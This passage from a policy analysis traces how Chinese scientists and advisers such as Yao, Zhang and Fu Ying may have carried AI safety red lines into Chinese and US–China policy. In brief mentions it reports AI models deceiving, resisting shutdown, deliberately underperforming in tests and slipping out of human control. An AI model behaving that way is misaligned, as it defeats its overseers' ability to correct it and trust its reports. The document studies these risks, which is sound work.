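In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram argues that Chinese experts usually avoid contradicting the Party but can speak fairly openly where its leaders have not settled on a view. The essay also suggests that some may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of visionaries, especially if their interest is recent and thin. That doesn't fit Yao well, because he had been mentioning the subject in public talks since about 2020. But the officials who let him speak were not necessarily persuaded.

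### Zhang's career and proposals

Zhang comes from industry. According to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he worked at Microsoft for 16 years and was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, responsible for its self-driving and cloud businesses. He also chaired Microsoft China and ran Microsoft's Asian research laboratory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. He moved to Tsinghua in 2020. Chinese technology executives may take a call for restraint more seriously from someone who has run a business like theirs.

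In May 2023, five months before the first dialogue, Zhang told CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, that countries should put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances (*AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). Taken literally, this would be a radical policy for a government that wants AI to drive economic growth.

He made a more practical proposal at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024. According to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*, he said developers should spend 10 per cent of their funds on studying risk. He thought the risks were still manageable while most models stayed in the virtual world, where they made errors and spread false information. He expected the risks to grow quickly once software controlled robots and drones or connected to the human brain, and again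 once economic, financial and military systems relied on AI.

Less than two weeks earlier, Zhang had signed the Beijing statement, asking developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. He may have thought a Chinese business audience would accept a tenth more readily. The two figures may also refer to different budgets, because Yicai did not report exactly which funds he meant. In any case, his proposal was about spending, and a company could follow it while building a system that crossed all five red lines.

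Zhang can also sound very optimistic about AI. In an interview that the World Internet Conference (2026) reported in March 2026, he predicted that robots could outnumber people by around 2035 and that people might work two days a week without losing pay. The following month, he signed a warning about AI-enabled attacks in London. The two views are compatible, but anyone who saw only the interview would not have learned that Zhang was worried.

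Zhang was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the British government commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led. Yao held the same title on the interim version of May 2024, according to Sheehan. Neither man represented China, because governments' nominees sat on a separate expert panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee. Panel members were supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, so Zeng was the report's official channel to Beijing.

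### The *Science* paper

Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Bengio and others, circulating it in October 2023 and publishing it in *Science* in May 2024. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that unchecked progress could end in mass death or human extinction. They described technical research that might prevent this and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

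The policy requests in the *Science* paper overlap a good deal with the Beijing statement. Both texts propose that governments register the most advanced systems and that developers have to show that their systems are safe. The paper also asks companies to commit in advance to particular safety measures if a system's capabilities cross a red line, and governments to be ready to license development or halt it. Unlike the Beijing statement, it does not list things that AI must never do, and its approach is closer to the early-warning thresholds that the dialogues adopted in Venice.

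The overlap makes the dialogues' influence harder to identify. A Chinese official who proposed model registration or the one-third share could have taken the idea from a famous journal without knowing about the dialogues. The conditions attached to the five Beijing limits are better evidence of the dialogues' influence because they do not appear in the paper.

### Whether prestige opens doors

There are good reasons to expect Chinese officials to listen to scientists like Yao. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. Sheehan finds that academics have a stronger voice there than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. Yao also has access to officials. He spoke with Shanghai's Party secretary during the week of the Shanghai dialogue and has a leading role in the AI safety association CnAISDA.

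Other scientists, however, have received the official invitations at the highest level. Gao and Zheng Nanning, who have both lectured the Politburo on AI, also sat on the science ministry's 2017 committee, but Yao did not. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an official post may count for as much as a Turing Award. In February 2026, the United Nations General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI, whose two Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian, according to NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Wang is also chief expert of the committee of about 170 members on which Zhang sits.

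Xi's letter fits the objection that a leader can honour a scientist for training talent and ignore his warnings. Xi wants China to depend less on foreign technology, and Yao trains people who can help, so Xi had a reason to praise him unrelated to extinction risk. An official reading the letter for instructions would have found a request for more innovation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains individual scientists.

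But the letter is poor evidence that Xi dismissed Yao's concerns. Xi was replying to a professor who had written to him about twenty years of teaching, and was unlikely to use that reply to announce a policy on AI risk. The letter probably made Yao harder for officials to ignore or silence, which helps if his message is unwelcome, but it does not show that any of them acted on his advice.

### Tracing their warnings into policy

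No official Chinese text shows traceable influence from the dialogues through either man. Such influence would be hard to establish because both were talking about AI risk before the dialogues began. If a minister took up one of Yao's warnings, Yao might have persuaded the minister without the dialogues playing any part.

Deception is the most promising match. In September 2026, fifteen months after Yao's remark, the standards body TC260 identified deception as a risk of AI models, according to MIRI. But the TC260 document also covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately underperformed in tests, so its drafters could have learned that models can deceive from those reports rather than from Yao.

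Zhang's 10 per cent would be a more useful marker because it differs from the figure in the dialogues' statements. If an official asked companies for 10 per cent, the figure would more likely have come from Zhang than from the statements. The phrase "red line" has other sources, even within AI policy. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* reported that government advisers at the Boao Forum in March 2026 wanted the state to set red lines for AI because they were worried about jobs and data security.

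Yao and Zhang both sit on the academic committee of Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, so they could have passed ideas to Xue, who does hold an advisory post. Colleagues at the same university also have plenty of other chances to talk, and they seldom leave a record of it.

Gao is also a serious rival source, despite his scepticism about timing. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, he and his co-authors described how a general AI might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and warned that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Officials who wanted a Chinese scientist's account of that danger already had one from Gao, who served on several of the government's high-level science advisory bodies.

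## Fu Ying and the unofficial security talks with the United States

Fu Ying is a diplomat, not a scientist, and she is best placed to influence the people who negotiate with other governments. She has taken part in two series of unofficial talks on AI. At IDAIS, she signed the five Beijing red lines. The other series, a dialogue with American security experts, covered a much narrower limit on AI and nuclear weapons. The Chinese and American presidents later endorsed that limit, so it is the best available test of whether unofficial talks can change policy.

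### Her career and her part in the dialogues

Fu was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to the biography printed with her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She was also a vice foreign minister and chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She is the founding chair of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

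In 2019 Fu proposed six principles for governing AI: well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. Almost any policy could fit under one of them, and none sets a testable limit. "Security" here translates the Chinese word *anquan*, which could equally mean "safety".

Fu was already thinking about loss of control that year, so IDAIS did not introduce her to the problem. In an opinion article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she recalls a discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. When Kissinger asked for the Chinese view of AI safety, she replied that humanity could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that if they used it against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand."

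Fu signed three IDAIS statements but did not help found the group. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her among the governance experts at the Shanghai meeting, who advised on international cooperation. Singer and colleagues count her among the policy entrepreneurs behind CnAISDA, China's AI safety association.

### The talks with Brookings

The talks with the Americans are older than IDAIS. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, described how they began in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. In July 2019 the centre held a session on AI at a peace forum in Beijing. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asked Fu whether the two could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. They held the first round that October. By June 2026 there had been fourteen, according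 to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

The Minderoo Foundation, a charity led by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, have funded the talks. Berggruen also helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so the two series have had both Fu and a sponsor in common.

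John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds with Fu. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former under secretary for policy in the Biden administration, later headed the American team. Other participants have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai. Xiao is also vice dean of the AI governance institute that Xue Lan directs.

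The two sides kept their discussions secret until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds. The participants had asked whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight such weapons needed, and whether to restrict the data used to train them. They agreed that the weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on five levels of autonomy. Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons would be hard to achieve and preferred to apply existing law to them.

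Later rounds became more structured. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said each side had written memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. He considered these especially useful because a country that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has an incentive to cut corners too. Schneider wrote hypothetical crises in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country the system belonged to. When the teams met in person, Chinese and American experts sometimes played on the same side. They also compiled a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024.

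The talks bind neither government, and participants regard that as an advantage. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the talks explore ideas for policy while leaving governments "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, he said, so they rely on outsiders for ideas and can adopt or ignore them. But this deniability also means that governments will seldom leave evidence of having used an idea. None of these accounts names an official who received a briefing or gives the date of one.

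### What the Brookings group proposed, and when

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not said this before, according to the NHPR public radio report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement was not a formal agreement.

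It also permits a military to use AI to detect incoming missiles, assess the attack and recommend a response, as long as a person decides whether to fire. War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs, argues that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

The Brookings group did not start with this limit. Neither Fu nor Allen mentioned nuclear decisions in their 2020 essays in Noema, although *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, also in Noema, described AI in nuclear command and control as a concern. Schneider recalled that her first set of scenarios included AI and nuclear use, but she did not say when the group discussed them.

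The group's agreement was public by April 2024, seven months before Lima. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Kahl and his colleague Ryan Hass wrote that both teams believed humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Three months earlier, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had suggested human control of nuclear decisions as an early topic for official talks.

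By then the governments were probably discussing it. In November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) cited a Hong Kong newspaper report that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge that month. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*), so negotiations must have begun by about the time of that report. Neither Brookings article could have prompted them, though the earlier private rounds might have.

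### Who gets the credit

Participants differ in how much credit they give the talks. Kahl said only that the presidents had "endorsed this principle", on which the two teams had already agreed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, arguing that five years of the talks laid the groundwork for the leaders' decision. Forrest traced the progress to the glossary, which is hard to believe because official negotiations had been under way for most of a year when it came out.

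Sullivan does not credit the talks. He calls unofficial dialogues valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments, and describes the statement as the product of official negotiation. But he ran the American side of that negotiation, and Brookings and Forrest have their own reasons to think the talks worked.

The talks began five years before the statement, so they could have influenced it. The wording is also close, but "human control" is a common phrase, and the presidents left out the more distinctive parts of the April version, in which humans control the "final" decision and are responsible for it.

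The talks had better possible routes into government than any of the red lines. Kahl had held a senior post in the administration that negotiated the statement, and Fu had been a vice minister in China's foreign ministry. Both could have telephoned former colleagues. But nobody has shown that either did so about this sentence, and Kahl may equally have brought the administration's existing position into the talks.

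Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons also has other strong possible sources. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear weapons in a paper for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published on Kissinger's website, called on America and China to work together to avert catastrophe. After officials from both countries held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, also suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a future topic. The Geneva meeting itself was probably not the source. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reported that the meeting was not thought to have covered nuclear weapons, and Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with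 different agendas.

Since Washington already held the principle, the talks' most likely contribution was to make Beijing more willing to state it. Sullivan says China was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and that its partner Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Chinese experts who had spent years discussing AI and nuclear war with Americans could have told their government that the proposal was not a trick. Such influence is plausible and would be important, but no one can trace it without a dated memo or an official's account.

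### Why this limit was easier to accept

Neither government had to give up anything it was using. CNAS (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that nuclear command systems in both countries still required human decisions. According to The Edge Singapore, Sullivan said on the day of the Lima meeting that neither country had been about to hand control of its weapons to AI. He called human control "a good place to start".

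The limit in the nuclear statement also applied only to the two states, and Biden and Xi commanded the weapons and could make the promise themselves. Most of the Beijing red lines apply to systems that companies build, so a government that adopted them would have to write rules, test models and perhaps stop a leading developer from releasing a product. It would also have to decide when an AI system was seeking power "unduly". The nuclear statement needed no such definition, and the absence of inspections mattered less because neither side wanted to let a machine launch its missiles.

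Chinese and American experts also held unofficial talks on the danger that cyberattacks could compromise nuclear command systems. Although this subject was also narrow, Jiang (2026) reports that the points they raised did not appear in policy between the two countries. A limit on such attacks might require each military to give up a way of spying on or disabling the other's forces, and it would be very difficult to verify.

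Even the easy limit took over a year and needed official negotiators. Such negotiators have rarely taken up the broader red lines. However, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

Scholars at Fu's centre now want to build on the nuclear statement. Sun Chenghao calls it a clear red line and suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to accept it, then extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes using unofficial talks to work out which other systems to cover. These proposals cautiously extend a limit that both governments already accept, which is very different from asking them to regulate frontier developers.

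### The disagreement with Bengio

In February 2025 Fu appeared with Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of IDAIS, at an event in Paris before an international AI summit. They disagreed over open-source AI, which in this debate mostly means models that anyone can download, run and modify.

Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find faults and fix them. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* quotes her as saying "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". In her article later that month, she added that open source suits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. She acknowledged that open source carries risks, but found the secrecy of some large companies more worrying.

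Bengio objected that criminals could misuse an open model. Its developer can't withdraw the copies they have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards. Bengio did concede that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, an open Chinese model, than in ChatGPT.

Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Fu's argument works best for accidental faults, which outsiders can report and a developer can correct in the next version. It is much weaker against a terrorist, who can keep using the old version. Bengio's argument is strong against terrorist misuse, but following it would leave the public dependent on what closed companies choose to disclose.

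Later evidence favours Bengio on misuse. The London statement of April 2026, which Yao and Zhang signed, described releasing frontier open-weight models as irreversible and said users routinely bypassed the safeguards on current models, especially open ones. But the signatories did not ask for a ban on open models.

Fu was also defending a national interest. She wrote that Chinese companies mostly favour open-source development, so strict limits on it would hurt them more than their closed American competitors. In the same article she accused the United States of trying to block China's technological progress. She treated this complaint about American export policy as a safety issue, listing geopolitical interference as a third concern after the risks of current applications and those of future systems.

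She may well have believed all of it, since many people outside China also support open models. She was franker about her own country on stage than in print. The BBC reported her saying that the Chinese "move faster" but that "it's full of problems". Her article mentions only that risks and challenges have emerged, and Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), her centre's account of the event, also leaves out the blunter remark. If she edits herself for publication, she may give officials franker advice in private than her articles suggest.

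### Whether Fu has carried the Beijing red lines into policy

No influence can be traced from the IDAIS red lines to government policy through Fu. The nuclear statement isn't evidence of it, even though it came eight months after she signed the red lines. The Beijing red line on weapons concerns AI that helps people design weapons of mass destruction, not who decides to launch them, and the Brookings talks were already more than four years old when she signed.

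Fu Ying's 2025 article is the best place to look for the dialogues' wording, because she wrote it to explain China's approach to AI safety to the public less than a year after the Beijing meeting. She includes none of the five limits and never uses the term "red line". She does write about testing and evaluating risks, but attributes this to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China released in October 2023, before she had signed any IDAIS statement.

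Fu Ying could plausibly carry red lines into government policy through her former ministry and through CnAISDA, which she says the government supported. But no official text lists her as a drafter, and no submission from her has become public.

The security talks may also have taken topics from a source other than the dialogues. In 2026 Xiao, from Fu's own centre, wrote that the Brookings talks and others like them now cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, all of which the dialogues had taken up. When she explained why cyberattacks and biology deserved particular attention, she cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Fu had praised the same report in Paris, after joking that she had not finished the Chinese translation of about 400 pages.

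## The Chinese AI safety institute counterpart and its 2025 Paris text

Individually, the four advisers have had little visible influence on official texts. But Xue, Yao and Fu worked together on CnAISDA, the association that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, the association shared a document that mentions red lines and, in the English version, early-warning thresholds. Several sentences in the document match the dialogues' statements so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

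### From Bletchley to Paris

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, but had no such body. A year later, ten members formed an international network of institutes and met in San Francisco. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), a Stanford University analysis, observers wondered whether the organisers had kept China out or Chinese officials had been slow.

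Several Chinese groups wanted to serve as the national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie study is the fullest account of CnAISDA, trace the first open enthusiasm to a June 2024 conference hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory. Chinese panellists there welcomed the idea of a national institute. The same month, Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the panel for the International AI Safety Report, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". New institutes opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, the second under Zeng, and websites appeared purporting to represent a Chinese national institute. Party leaders had meanwhile endorsed AI safety supervision as a goal, which some people took as a sign that an official institute was coming.

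In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. Zeng may have known what the government was planning, or the founders may have taken over a name already in use. The new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai did not become members of CnAISDA, but Zeng became one of its leading experts through the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

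### Who belongs to it, and who stands behind it

CnAISDA has eight member institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is an unusual member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to argue for development so that CnAISDA does not represent only safety researchers.

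The association's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu are also based. The Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, organised the Paris launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Xue and Yao had both signed the Venice statement five months earlier.

The association's tie to the government is less clear. Fu said in Paris that China had set it up "with government support", according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Asked why China had not founded a single institute, she replied that many ministries, institutions and companies were working on AI safety and that a network let all of them take part. Singer and colleagues give a less flattering but broadly compatible explanation, that a network spared the government from having to pick a winner.

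Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), wrote that CnAISDA represents the Chinese side in dealings with foreign safety institutes. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) called it "semi-governmental". DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office, though the state supervises every member. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had sponsored it, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Later in 2025 they reported, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that an official of that commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. This makes their guess more likely, but it does not establish who is in charge of CnAISDA.

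The organization's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home.

### How firm the Carnegie study is

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Their findings about CnAISDA's members and functions are solid and match other accounts. Their account of the rival bids is more tentative, citing rumours and groups that "appeared" to be competing. Some of their interviewees probably helped to found the association, which would have given them a reason to make its origins sound purposeful.

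The paper infers that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, since the association has little to do inside China. The inference is persuasive, because a government that mainly wanted to test dangerous models would have given the association staff and powers.

Their boldest suggestion is that the association "may be influencing" China's leaders. They cite a speech by Xi and the summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025. This evidence shows a resemblance and a plausible sequence of events, but they have no adviser's report or official's account to establish a connection. They therefore hedge the claim and treat the association's influence on domestic policy as an open question.

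### The six proposals

The Paris document is called the Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development. Singer and colleagues reprint an excerpt in English and Chinese, with a preamble and six proposals:

1. A global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the main forum and national safety institutes exchanging good practice.
2. Joint efforts against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
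3. Cooperation between scientists and governments on the gravest risks, including red lines and early warning, and more investment in safety research.
4. More sharing of information about standards, regulation and research.
5. Joint technical work, with research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help for countries with less developed AI, from infrastructure to platforms for testing.

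Much of this is existing government policy. The second proposal lists terrorism, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups in the same Chinese words as the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China released in October 2023. The opening sentence, about AI as a new area of human development, also comes almost unchanged from that initiative, along with wording about consultation and shared benefits. Xue told the audience in Paris that the association's purpose was to implement the initiative.

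Other passages are closer to the dialogues' statements than to any government text. The Venice signatories had written that early international steps showed that cooperation was possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that states had founded safety institutes to advance testing, research and standards. The Paris drafters make the same points in the same order. Their Chinese phrase for advancing testing, research and standard-setting is identical to the one in the official translation of the Venice statement, which Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reprinted in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Singer and colleagues connect these three functions with the original plans for the British institute, but the Venice translation is a closer match.

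The drafters also mention "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign of progress, but do not name any. The phrase probably refers to the dialogues, since the Beijing and Venice texts both have "consensus statement" in their titles.

The first proposal draws less obviously on the Beijing statement, in which IDAIS participants wanted registration to show governments the most advanced AI in their countries and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Paris text proposes that the international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation" of dangerous ones. The Chinese version is even closer to the Beijing statement, because the word translated as "proliferation" is *fenfa*, which means distribution.

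But the Paris text keeps the idea without its mechanism. It does not mention registration, which would oblige a company to tell its own government about a model, and "the international community" has no office where a company could register one.

### The sentence about red lines

The third proposal is the most important for tracing the dialogues' influence. The English version calls for scientists and governments to establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and to "set early warning thresholds" for any AI that could pose catastrophic or existential dangers to humanity. The Chinese version calls for *further* scientific consensus on them and for early warning (*yujing*) of such systems, but doesn't mention thresholds.

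| Text | On red lines | On early warning | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024, English | Lists five limits | Absent | "catastrophic or even existential risks" |
| Venice statement, September 2024, English | "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "early-warning thresholds" | Catastrophic |
| Venice statement, Chinese | The same, with "further" | Thresholds | Catastrophic |
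| Paris text, February 2025, English | Consensus, without "further" | Thresholds | Catastrophic or existential |
| Paris text, Chinese | Consensus, with "further" | Warning only | Catastrophic or existential |

The Chinese wording on red lines in the Paris text differs from the Chinese translation of the Venice statement only in how it expresses "on". The English version of the Paris text keeps the Venice thresholds, which the Chinese lacks, but omits the word "further", which the Chinese includes. The mention of existential risk is closer to the Beijing statement, since the Venice statement refers only to catastrophe.

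Because the Paris text sets no threshold, a government could answer its call for early warning with an occasional bulletin. Setting a threshold would mean choosing a measure, deciding on a level and testing models against it. The Venice statement also required a safety case from any developer whose model exceeded the threshold. The Paris text attaches no consequence in either language.

The Chinese text may have been softened on purpose, so that officials at home would not see a demand for measurable limits on Chinese companies. A loose translation is at least as likely, because someone softening the text would surely have started with "red lines" or "existential", and the Chinese keeps both. *Yujing* is a common official word, used for floods and storms, and the Venice translators had also used it in their rendering of "tripwires". Either way, an official who read only the Chinese would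 not have learned that the scientists wanted thresholds.

Both versions call for consensus on red lines without listing any, so they omit the five Beijing limits. They also omit the demand that developers prove their systems safe, and none of the six proposals would require a Chinese company to change what it does.

### Testing the link to the dialogues

The Paris launch came five months after the Venice meeting and eleven months after the Beijing one, so the people involved had time to reuse the statements and could still have had them in mind.

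The wording is the strongest evidence in any of the cases involving the four advisers. "Red line" alone would be weak evidence, since Chinese officials use the term for many things. The call for further scientific consensus on both risks and red lines is much more unusual, and it appears beside early warning in both the Venice and Paris texts. The echoes in the preamble and the first proposal make coincidence even less likely.

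Four advisers could have carried the wording from Venice to Paris. Yao attended the Venice meeting, Tsinghua AIR reports that Fu, Xue and Zeng joined it remotely, and all four then helped to build or represent CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues do not identify who drafted the Paris document. Somebody at another member institution could also have copied from the Venice translation, which was public by then, but the wording would still have come from the dialogues.

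Other sources can explain parts of the text. The 2023 government initiative explains the passage on terrorism and crime. Early-warning thresholds had precedents in AI companies' safety policies, as the Venice signatories acknowledged. Companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had also promised to define levels of risk that would trigger safety measures. None of these sources explains the near-identical Chinese sentences.

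The dialogues therefore have traceable influence on the Paris document, which appears to match their wording more closely than any other Chinese text with government backing so far. But some of the people who had signed a statement in September helped to found the association that repeated parts of it in February, before an international audience. There is no record that they had to persuade a sceptical ministry of anything.

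Some of the ideas may also have started in China. Singer and colleagues report that Xue led the drafting of a paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The paper came out in July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories used the same phrase in their statement's title.

Government backing is weaker than official status. Lower officials have to take account of a policy issued in the name of a ministry or a Party body, but CnAISDA cannot oblige anyone to do anything. Its supporters in government could have valued it as a way into foreign meetings without adopting, or even reading, each of its proposals. If a foreign diplomat asked whether China favoured early-warning thresholds, the foreign ministry could truthfully answer that a network of research institutions did. Even the organisers gave the document little attention in their report on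 the launch, which describes the speeches at length but not the six proposals.

### What CnAISDA has done since

Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following month would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. The association held several well-attended panels there, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how countries might verify one another's claims about AI and what risks AI agents could create together. It also reissued a slightly expanded set of Chinese companies' safety commitments, though DeepSeek and some other earlier signatories were missing. An article in AI Frontiers concluded that the association had so far taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks.

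CnAISDA had few means of doing more. At that point it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

CnAISDA's members do the testing. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have all evaluated models, in some cases for catastrophic risks such as help with making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in the translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round in 2026. These institutions tested models before CnAISDA existed and could continue without it.

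By the summer of 2026 the association's discussions, at least, had become more technical. On 18 July it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for frontier AI, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people came, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented new safety benchmarks and an automated testing system, both from a Tsinghua team. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", which has no counterpart among the Beijing limits. The institute's account includes neither red lines nor thresholds.

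The workshop shows that CnAISDA can bring foreign officials and Chinese scientists together, which is roughly what its founders said it was for. American policy has made this harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which does not forbid scientific conversation but gives American researchers a reason to be careful.

CnAISDA is much less visible in talks between governments. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, found China's presence at the February 2026 summit noticeably quieter than in Paris, where CnAISDA had been prominent. A Chinese vice minister held the bilateral exchanges in India, according to Tsinghua University. In May, the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues. There is no public sign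 that CnAISDA has a seat in it.

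## Party leadership statements on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Ministries can ignore a proposal from CnAISDA, but not a decision by Communist Party leaders. If the leaders adopted a red line for AI, officials throughout the country would have to repeat it and some would have to enforce it. But the leaders have written little about AI risk, and they have mostly used long-standing official phrases, so any outside influence is hard to see.

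### The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety

The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. A third plenum takes place about once every five years and sets the direction of economic and social policy. This one produced a decision with 300 reforms to complete by 2029. According to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the decision mentions AI four times: as a strategic industry, as a subject for international cooperation, in a passage on managing the internet, and as a safety problem.

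The safety passage is a single clause of twelve Chinese characters. In the official English translation, the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", but the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, an English version of the Party's study guide to the decision from the American think tank CSIS, uses "AI security regulatory system" instead.

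The clause comes at the end of an item on public safety, after emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not politically sensitive chatbot text, because the decision covers generative AI separately. The inference is reasonable, but the same sentence also covers cybersecurity, and the whole item belongs to a chapter on national security.

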